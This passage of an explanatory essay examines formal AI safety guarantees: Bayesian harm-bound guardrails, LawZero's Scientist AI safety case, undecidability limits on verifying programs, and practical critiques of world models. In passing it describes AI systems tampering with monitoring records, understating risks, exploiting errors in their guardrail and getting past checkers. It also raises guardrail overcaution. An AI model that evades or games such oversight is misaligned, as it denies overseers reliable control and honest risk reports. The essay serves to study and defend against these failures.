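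This result is elegant but hard to use. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell how many observations it takes before the guarantee holds. The result also assumes that the observations are independent, which Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic. Data from an agent's own actions aren't independent, because each action depends on what the agent has already observed and affects what it observes next.

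### Deriving a bound for dependent data

The other setting does not assume independence. The derivation starts with a limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall, because bad luck can make a false theory look better for a while.

In the hospital example, the two theories about the supplier have weights of 0.9 for "reliable" and 0.1 for "fragile". If the supplier really is reliable, the next delivery has a 5% chance of being late. A late delivery would cut the true theory's weight to 0.5, and a punctual one would raise it to about 0.94. One divided by that weight starts at 1/0.9, or about 1.11. It would rise to 2 after a late delivery and fall to about 1.064 after a punctual one, so its expected value after the delivery is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1.064, which is still about 1.11. Bengio and colleagues prove more generally that if the true theory generates the data, the expected value of one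 divided by its weight never rises.

The next step uses Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. If a positive quantity's expected value never rises, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and never borrows has at most a 10% chance of ever holding £10. So the true theory's weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its starting value. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its starting value.

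The rest is algebra. The largest product of weight and harm on the list is at least as large as the true theory's own product. Dividing by the true theory's weight therefore gives a number at least as large as the true chance of harm. Nobody knows the true theory's current weight, but replacing it with the lower limit from the previous step can only make the result larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, at every moment and for every action:

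true chance of harm ≤ (largest value of current weight × predicted harm) / (δ × true theory's starting weight)

Suppose the hospital began with ten equally weighted theories, and the evidence has nearly eliminated every theory except A, B and C. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.006 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.6. If the hospital instead began with a thousand equally weighted theories and ended with the same three, the bound is 0.006 / (0.1 × 0.001), or 60. This bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1, although the evidence about A, B and C hasn't changed.

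### Why a longer list of theories loosens the bound

The hospital had a good reason to start with a thousand theories. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory and some theory in which a given harm can happen, though it can't help with an outcome that no theory includes. But the starting weights have to add up to one, so a longer list leaves less weight for each theory. Calculating the bound involves dividing by the true theory's starting weight, so a smaller weight makes the bound higher.

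More evidence tightens the bound only up to a point. Suppose the hospital started with ten theories, A is true, and A's weight eventually approaches 1. The bound then levels off at 0.001 / 0.01, or 10%, which is a hundred times the real risk.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can exceed 1, and they offer a stronger one based on a shortlist. They rank the theories by current weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the shortlist. When it is, the true chance of harm is at most the highest chance predicted by any theory on the shortlist. With δ = 0.1, the two bounds for the hospital's order are as follows.

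| True theory's starting weight | Weaker bound | Shortlist | Shortlist bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | A, B | 5% |
| 0.1 | 60% | A, B, C | 60% |
| 0.001 | 6,000% | A, B, C | 60% |

The shortlist bound can never exceed 100%, but a longer starting list can still let a theory with very little weight block the order. In the last row, the cut-off is about one ten-thousandth of the total weight, so a fourth theory with a current weight of 0.0002 would get onto the shortlist. If that theory predicted near-certain harm, it alone would block the order.

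Choosing α also requires a figure for the true theory's starting weight, but nobody knows which theory is true. If there are a thousand equally weighted theories and one of them is true, its weight is 0.001. Infinitely many theories can't all have equal weight, so a common choice is to halve a theory's weight for each additional bit needed to write it down. A theory that is 20 bits longer than another then starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. An accurate theory of the hospital's suppliers and patients is unlikely to be among the shortest.

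### When the true theory is missing

Every version of the bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, and the data are independent, the weight moves to whichever listed theory has the lowest relative entropy, a measure of how much worse a theory predicts the observed data than the truth would. But a theory can predict the observed data very well and still be badly wrong about harm.

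For example, suppose 10% of the hospital's deliveries are late, and a large order would overfill the cold store and lead to a shortage 30% of the time. The hospital considers two theories. The "roomy" theory correctly puts late deliveries at 10% but puts the risk from a large order at 1%. The "cramped" theory correctly puts that risk at 30% but puts late deliveries at 20%.

The hospital starts with equal weights and watches 100 ordinary deliveries, of which 10 are late. The cramped theory's weight falls from 50% to about 2.5%, then to below 0.1% after another 100 deliveries with 10 late. With δ = 0.1, the cramped theory drops off the shortlist within the first 100 deliveries, and the guardrail reports a risk of 1% when the real risk is 30%. More ordinary deliveries only make the hospital more confident in the theory that is wrong about harm, because they provide no evidence about an overfilled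 cold store.

If the list had also included the true combination of 10% and 30%, the guardrail would have worked. Ordinary deliveries can't distinguish the true theory from the roomy one, so both would have stayed on the shortlist, and the guardrail would have reported 30%. This is an advantage over averaging. Bengio and colleagues describe a related case, in which one theory treats harm as what happened and another treats it as what the monitoring system recorded. While the recording works, the data can't distinguish the two, so a long enough shortlist keeps both. An AI system could then avoid tampering with the records without first having to learn from a failure, if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

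If the true theory is not among those being weighted, the weights may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories with equal and opposite biases, such as 60% heads and 60% tails. Both theories are equally far from the truth, so the weight swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

### Attempts to do without the true theory

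Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data still holds if the nearest theories take the place of the missing true one. That is reassuring about predictions of the data but not about harm. In the cold-store example, the result guarantees only that the hospital will end up believing the theory with the 1% risk. Bengio and colleagues also suggest, as an open problem, using partial theories that explain only what matters for the decision, so that the bound would no longer require one theory that describes everything correctly.

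*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on the forum LessWrong, makes the harsher argument that checking realizability means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The forum automatically rejected the note under its rule against text written with language models, so it carries no authority, but the argument can be judged separately. It goes too far, because a hospital might have good reason to think that the truth is among a thousand theories without knowing which one it is, and deriving a limit on harm from that list is useful. But for an agent that acts freely in society, it is hard to see what could justify confidence that the list contains the truth.

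Statisticians have met the same problem in much simpler settings. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) concerns linear models, a standard statistical tool, and proposes a repair for cases where Bayesian inference goes wrong because the model is wrong. One way to make Bayesian updating more cautious is to raise the probability each theory gives the data to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of one half, the cramped theory would still have about 14% of the weight after 100 deliveries, enough to stay on the shortlist. But its weight would fall to 2.5% after 200 deliveries, so the hospital would only have delayed the mistake.

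In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to set out in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case. The truth has to lie inside one of the sets, but nobody has to specify it exactly. The hospital could adopt the hypothesis that 10% of deliveries are late and that the risk from a large order is anywhere from 0% to 40%. This hypothesis includes the truth, but the hospital has to plan for a 40% risk. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models also use sets of distributions and involve the same trade-off.

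There is some evidence that agents can learn this way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices among options whose payoffs follow such a set of distributions, and proves limits on how much a learner loses while learning. It describes this as only scratching the surface, and leaves open when the algorithm can run efficiently. It also proposes an extension to reinforcement learning, in which actions change the situation the agent faces next. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies that setting and, as its title indicates, claims an advantage in the worst case. Both papers are about learning to act well, which falls short of certifying that an action in the real world is safe.

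### A test with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The problem was small enough for exact calculation. It had ten options, each with ten features that could be present or absent. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward, and an option's average reward was the number of those features it had. Since each feature either added to the reward or didn't, there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories, all with equal starting weights.

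The agent could make up to 25 choices per episode, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best option, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent favoured options with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit might.

The agent played 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and with several limits on the chance of an explosion. The "cheating" guardrail, which used the true theory, almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low, but not when it was 10% per choice, because small risks add up. If every choice had a 10% chance of an explosion, about 93% of full episodes would end in one. With a guardrail that used the average over theories, there were no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits, and the agent generally earned less reward than with the cheating guardrail.

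When α was near 1, the shortlist guardrail rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. When α was near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the average. The guardrail based on the theorem for independent data was also very cautious, even though the agent's data weren't independent.

The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, it guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α that the shortlist won't underestimate the risk. That is about 49% when α is 0.0005, and the guarantee disappears once α reaches about 0.001. In practice, at larger values of α, the shortlist overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem required, but mostly because it overestimated the risk of safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion,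 a shortlist with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

The experiment also satisfied realizability by design, since the hidden list was always one of the 1,024 theories. It therefore shows the downsides of the guardrails when this central assumption holds, but not what happens when it fails.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The first is overcaution, which they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce. Two more are the computational problems of estimating the weights and of finding the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action. The other three are how to use partial theories, how to turn a written description of harm into a variable, and how to allow for errors in a learned predictor. These errors are especially worrying because the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

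Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power brings the estimated weights closer to the exact ones, so this kind of safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. More computing power can also make a longer list of theories manageable, but even exact weights don't help if the true theory isn't on the list.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

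For any realistic list of theories, a trained neural network would have to estimate each theory's weight, and it might make systematic errors, which would be worse than random ones. If its training rewarded the effects of its answers, it could learn to understate risks to bring about some other outcome. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal that Bengio co-leads, is trying to build a predictor without such goals, called the Scientist AI.

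*The Scientist AI*, a LawZero white paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system with two parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. The generator can be creative or even misleading, because nothing it proposes takes effect without the estimator's approval. The estimator has to be neutral, and LawZero relies on two features of its training to achieve this.

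The first feature is contextualization, which separates facts from claims. The training data record that a particular source said the Earth is flat, and leave the estimator to infer the Earth's actual shape. If flat-Earth text became widespread online, the estimator would learn more about the people who wrote it, without necessarily becoming more confident that the Earth is flat. The second is consequence invariance. Training never uses information about the effects of the estimator's answers, so it can't reward answers for influencing the world. The estimator can still predict the consequences of answers, including its own.

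Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present a formal safety case for this design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the predicted odds of a specified harm too much compared with withholding it. This assumes that withholding is the safe default. They say that cases where refusing is itself risky, as in the hospital case, need separate analysis.

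The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm above an acceptable level even behind the guardrail. The theorem groups predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, as measured by the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000.

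The proof takes a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. They argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument is plausible, and it is a good reason to avoid rewarding a guardrail for the results of its answers.

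The case for a small *R* is weaker. In an illustration by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to miss the danger on 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure does. A predictor might miss all 10,000 warnings because it doesn't recognise one style of manipulation, and the share could then be close to 1%. Researchers could refute a small *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but as Bengio and colleagues say, failing to find them wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

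LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, describes it as based on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the predictor, such as a pipeline that uses it to control a hospital's purchasing agent.

The safety case also assumes realizability, and defends this assumption by using an enormous list of theories. The list includes any causal model that someone could express in language, mathematics or code, and so every known scientific model. This is more convincing than a list somebody wrote by hand. However, the starting weights strongly favour short descriptions. The guardrail also relies on the predictor's overall probability of harm, with a safety margin, whereas the 2024 paper used the most cautious theory on a shortlist. The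 theorem measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting weights. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't settle whether those probabilities adequately reflect the real hazards.

In the cold-store example, suppose the true theory takes seven more bits to write down than the roomy one, and so starts with 1/128 of the roomy theory's weight. Both theories predict ordinary deliveries equally well, so observing those deliveries never changes the ratio. A predictor that had ruled out every other theory and accurately reported the weighted average of these two would put the risk at about 1.2%, when the real risk is 30%. A predictor using a shortlist with a low enough cut-off would have reported 30%.

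## The case that complete prediction is impossible in principle

So far, the hospital's guarantees have failed because its model was wrong. Demand exceeded the assumed range, or the true theory was not on the list. Some critics go further and argue that no procedure could separate harmful actions from harmless ones in every case, even with a perfect model of the world, an agreed definition of harm and a computer with unlimited memory. This objection concerns completeness in the logician's sense, which means that a verifier can settle every safety question about its model. It rests on a theorem about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

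### Programs that may never stop

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is unproven, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

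The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it couldn't be perfect.

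In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, using squaring numbers as the example property. To find out whether a computation ever stops, we could write a program that takes a number, runs the computation, and then squares the number. If the computation stops, the program squares numbers; otherwise, it never produces an output. A perfect test for whether a program squares numbers would therefore solve the halting problem, which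 is impossible.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to AI. The paper uses a test program that runs any chosen computation in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then runs an instruction that harms people. The program does harm only if the computation finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program does harm would solve the halting problem.

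Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. In the hospital's version, the purchasing agent submits a program that cancels every order if it finds an exception. To judge this program correctly, the pipeline would have to settle whether an exception exists, which mathematicians have not done. Pérez-Acle ran a similar program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test.

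Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure always finishes and correctly determines, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. The proof doesn't show that any particular AI is dangerous or impossible to verify.

The argument extends from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, by assuming that the AI can simulate any program on any input and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms people.

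*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes the conclusion. It points out that engineers want to know about particular programs. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The response also argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

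The second of these points matters more. A single fixed program can be just as unpredictable as programs in general if it runs whatever code it receives as input. An agent that can only fill in an order form avoids this problem. But many useful agents write and run code, like the agent in *SafePred* that changed its computer's version of Python, so the assumption is fairly realistic for them.

Alfonseca and colleagues also show that even very small programs can be extremely hard to predict. Among simple machines with only five internal states, the longest known run that eventually stopped took 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other such machines appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024, using methods designed for those cases, even though no general method exists.

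The theorem simplifies formal prediction in some ways, since it takes the definition of harm as given and leaves out suppliers, patients and weather. But it also allows programs unlimited time and memory, requires the checker to be right every time, and doesn't let the checker decline to judge a program. The theorem doesn't apply to a pipeline that drops any one of these last three conditions, though dropping one makes the pipeline somewhat less useful.

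### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Linux has a verifier for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside its kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. The proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend follows the same principle. Such a verifier rejects some safe programs because it cannot prove them safe.

Pérez-Acle proves that any gatekeeper with sound approval rules must refuse some safe programs. For any such rules, someone can write a program that searches for a proof of its own safety under them and does harm if it finds one. Sound rules can never approve this program, so it never finds a proof and is safe, even though the gatekeeper refuses it. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rules, and adding a rule to approve it creates a new set of rules that refuses another safe program.

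The practical concern is how many useful programs the gatekeeper refuses besides that one. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, and methods that never approved an unsafe program certified 98.2% of them as safe. A cruder rule, which allowed a model only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. An exact method could have accepted all of the safe models, so the rule's crudeness caused these refusals. These systems are far too simple for the percentages to apply to real agents, but they show that a simple rule can refuse a larger share of safe systems as systems grow.

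However, a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable list that includes everything it must approve and nothing harmful. The hospital could require its agent to submit every order on a standard form and refuse all other programs. The agent then couldn't do anything that requires more freedom, such as writing a program to negotiate with several suppliers at once.

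The kind of rule also affects what anyone can prove. If the hospital forbids its agent to cancel orders, a single cancellation proves a violation, but no record of past behaviour can prove that the agent will never cancel one. If every request must eventually get an answer, observation alone can't prove even a violation, because a late answer might still arrive. Pérez-Acle recommends phrasing requirements as actions an observer can see. The hospital could require the agent to record a pharmacist's signature before its first order. A finite record can settle whether the agent did so, but it proves only that somebody signed, not that the order was safe.

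### Limiting time and memory

If a program may run for at most an hour, a checker can always get the right answer by running it in isolation for an hour. The Ethereum blockchain uses a similar limit. Users pay for each step of computation with a limited amount of "gas", so every transaction eventually ends.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use almost the entire time limit on some programs. As in Turing's proof, a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any checker that finishes early enough will be wrong about that program. In a simulation, eight checkers each faced a program written to defeat it, under time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half the time and one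 that searched its text for the forbidden instruction.

Short tests did much better on programs that nobody had written to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the set. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Undecidability is therefore a minor concern if the agent writes ordinary programs, but a serious one if it has learned to get past the checker.

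Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem can in principle be solved for any of them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. But a machine with just one megabit of memory has 2 to the power of one million possible states, far too many to examine.

Limiting the program's running time also doesn't limit how long its consequences last. The agent's program can run for one second and place an order that leads to a shortage next winter. To find that harm, the pipeline has to simulate the world until winter. The hospital has to decide how far ahead the pipeline should look, and the pipeline will miss any harm that comes after that point.

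### Building agents that always stop

Developers can also restrict which agents they build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can verify every AI system. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties.

Melo and colleagues begin with ordinary neural networks, which always stop because they perform a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. If the input has a fixed length of *L* bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and submit each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. This makes the safety question decidable, meaning that some procedure always answers it correctly, but they acknowledge that trying every input is impractical.

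They suggest instead running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes one the judge has already approved. In the hospital, the system could replace a rejected order with the usual one. Running the judge this way takes much less computation than testing every input, but the judge has to run every time, and the substitutes make the system less accurate.

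The halting problem returns with agents because an agent runs a language model in a loop that may continue indefinitely, even if the model itself stops after each answer. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps, or designing the agent so that it always reaches one of a few final states. They suggest about 32 such states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. They also propose giving the agent an objective in which the penalty for continuing to run eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter because it works only if the agent pursues that objective.

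Melo and colleagues say that a machine that halts isn't necessarily aligned, and that checking it may still take too long. They also assume that somebody has already supplied the judge. In the hospital example, judging whether an order would leave patients without medicine requires a model of suppliers and patients. Their approach removes the obstacle that Turing found, but the hospital still has to predict the order's effects on the world.

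Alfonseca and colleagues seem to go too far in rejecting restricted systems as useless for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. An AI with a fixed amount of computing time could still write a vaccination plan for people to assess. Restrictions would limit software development agents more, since much of their value comes from writing and running new code.

### The cost of exact calculation

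Even when a question is decidable, the calculation may take too long. Suppose the hospital's model has 50 yes-or-no variables, such as whether each supplier delivers on time and whether the cold store works. These have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 13 days to check them all. With 80 variables, it would need about 38 million years.

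A Bayesian network reduces this work by recording which variables directly affect which others. If the variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, the computer can update one probability at a time. For 50 variables, this takes about 200 multiplications instead of going through 10¹⁵ combinations. More generally, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many variables the calculation has to consider together, rather than on the total number.

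Some networks lack this structure. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast for every network could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems quickly, including many scheduling problems and logic puzzles. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Each of the puzzle's 50 yes-or-no unknowns becomes a fair coin, and a variable called "solved" is true exactly when the coins satisfy every condition of the puzzle. The probability that "solved" is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so exact inference would reveal whether it has one.

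Cooper's result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that calculating probabilities in the hospital's own network is hard. Engineers can often choose a model with a simpler structure, although they may have to leave out real connections. If one storm can delay every supplier, a model that treats the delays as independent will be easy to calculate but will underestimate the chance of a shortage. Even if typical cases are easy, that is little reassurance when an agent searches for actions that the pipeline can't evaluate.

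The usual alternative is approximation. A computer can generate random scenarios from the model and count how many end in harm. With 10,000 scenarios, it will usually estimate a 1% risk to within about 0.2 percentage points, however many variables there are. But if the risk is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 scenarios will include the harm. In the logic puzzle, sampling would almost certainly miss a single solution among 2⁵⁰ combinations. Sampling also becomes slow after an unusual observation. If only one scenario in a million matches what the hospital has just observed, the computer has to generate about a million scenarios to get one it can use.

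Alfonseca and colleagues accept approximation as the practical response to undecidability, with an error rate that may be extremely small but never zero. Approximation works best for common harms, while the harms that most worry people may be rare and severe. A pipeline that uses approximation has to add this error to the uncertainty about whether the model is right.

### Recent claims of impossibility

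Since 2025, several papers have presented further limits on AI safety. Many extend the results of Turing and Rice, and their conclusions depend on requiring one system to handle every possible case.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. It argues that no fixed, sound verifier can certify every compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity, whatever its computing resources. A verifier may still certify some very complex cases, and a different verifier may certify cases that the first one misses. For example, a program that orders ten doses and contains a million random characters of comments is very complex by this measure, but its safety may be easy to prove. Hasan recommends that each case come with its own proof, which in effect means refusing any case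 that lacks one.

The 2025 preprint *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* examines what a well-behaved AI system could determine about other programs. It extends an impossibility result about halting to whether a program ever enters a predefined "harmful" state, under the same conditions as Rice's theorem. According to Pérez-Acle, the argument allows the system to abstain. Abstaining can therefore keep an AI checker from giving wrong answers, but it doesn't enable the checker to answer every question.

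*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims that any sufficiently expressive AI will exhibit unpredictable behaviour. This doesn't follow from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that it relies on. An ordinary computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but one that runs only a hospital's payroll can be predictable. The argument needs the extra assumption that the AI will actually run programs whose behaviour nobody can predict.

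*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, a paper by Nayebi in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, identifies a different kind of limit. Nayebi studies how much information people and AI systems have to exchange to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. Once there are enough objectives or participants, they cannot avoid exchanging some minimum amount of information, however much computing power they have. This result does not prove that agreement is impossible.

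The most sweeping claim is the "alignment trap", a preprint's argument that safe and highly capable AI is unattainable, for which it offers five separate proofs. One of them, about the amount of information in safety rules, belongs with the problem of defining harm. The geometric proof is meant to show that safe neural networks make up a zero share of all possible networks, so training would almost never find one. It assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously as its parameters change. But then a network with some margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change, and the safe networks around it make up more than a zero share.

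The attempt to extend this result to systems with a small permitted error rate contains a simpler mistake. It treats the networks that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true. The preprint's own simulation also conflicts with the claim, since a small but nonzero share of randomly chosen policies (186 of 50,000, or 0.372%) met a hazard limit of 1%. A related calculation assumes its conclusion by supposing that exactly one possible behaviour is safe, but the hospital can usually choose among several safe orders.

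The computational part of the argument is sounder. It constructs a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is safe only if the formula is true for every combination of inputs. Checking such policies is as hard as solving a well-known class of logic problems. However, with *m* yes-or-no inputs, the proof covers only error limits below 1 in 2ᵐ. For 50 inputs, this is about a million times stricter than the one-in-a-billion limit that the preprint predicts society will demand. With fewer than 30 inputs, the proof covers a one-in-a-billion limit, but a computer can check every combination because there are at most about half a billion.

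## The case that the real world is too hard to model accurately

A verifier can answer every question about its model of a hospital correctly and still be wrong about the hospital, because the model, which somebody had to write, may be inaccurate. Practical critics of formal prediction focus on the difficulty of writing the model. They say that even if an adequate model is possible in principle, nobody has the scientific rules or the measurements to build one for the harms that matter most, and nobody is likely to have them soon.

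### Rules and measurements that nobody has

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof works on symbols that follow fully specified rules. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules, so a proof about a physical system is at best a proof about a rough approximation of it. Engineers routinely use such approximations, for instance to calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but they call the result an estimate and more often base it on past failures than on a forward-looking model.

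Dickson's best example is the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the program wouldn't fail because of bugs in its own code. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the program. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which programming faults make up about 20% of the risk. If those figures are right, flawless software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

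Dickson also argues that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone can't crash, somebody would already have produced a few such proofs, because they would be worth a great deal of money. Self-driving cars have attracted heavy investment and put lives at risk, and their makers do use formal verification, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises such proofs within a year or two. It is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI makes proofs much easier to produce. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but he says the harder work comes earlier, when people have to build the model and write the specification, and he sees little evidence that AI will soon transform that part.

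To show how far away the models are, he considers whether a virus with a given genome would harm people. He argues that the only way to predict this precisely is to simulate the virus together with a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes, and they chose an artificially simple cell to make this possible.

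A simulation also needs initial conditions, the facts about the present state of the world from which it calculates the future. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a full map of just one person's brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson concludes that even people with a perfect set of rules would lack the initial conditions.

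The hospital with the purchasing agent faces both problems on a small scale. To predict how many patients will need a drug next month, it needs a rule for how an infection spreads through the town and a count of the people who have the infection today, most of whom haven't seen a doctor.

Much of Dickson's argument depends on the word "precisely". A doctor can predict that untreated rabies will kill a patient without simulating a single cell, because many outcomes don't depend on the details. But this kind of prediction relies on earlier cases, and the virus in Dickson's example is new. The open question is whether anything between a full simulation and a record of past cases would be good enough for a guarantee.

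### Moving the problem

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds reaches a similar view from his experience in software testing. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to check their code against many automatically generated inputs. He says he likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety research, but he objects that some papers claim too much for it.

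Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification that is supposed to ensure them, the program that implements it, and reality. For the hospital, the property might be that no patient goes without medicine, and the specification might be that every order contains at least 120 doses. A proof can show that the purchasing program meets that specification, but patients could still go without medicine if the delivery lorry gets a flat tyre.

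The guaranteed safe AI framework adds a world model to represent reality. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what they are afraid of and working out why each thing would or wouldn't happen.

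Moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to work on. A written model includes a demand range that a pharmacist can object to, and it allows calculations that a list of threats doesn't. Such a list, which is what threat modelling produces, is less likely to be mistaken for a guarantee. It can also be useful without numbers. If the hospital's list includes "the cold store fails", the hospital can buy a second cooling unit without knowing the probability of failure. Both methods draw on the same knowledge of suppliers, patients and equipment, so anything missing from that knowledge will be missing from both. The objection is therefore strongest against people who treat the proof as the achievement and the model as preparation for it.

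Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small neural network, with a few billion numerical parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This is true, but it doesn't seem to count against the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, because their verifier can check the network's output, such as a proposed order, without verifying the network itself.

### Known physics and systems built for proof

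Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, replied to Dickson in the comments under the post. He agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He flatly disagreed about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that existing theories account for everything in ordinary human experience. These theories are known to work for energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10. The exceptions are conditions such as those around black holes, which an AI on Earth would find very hard to reproduce.

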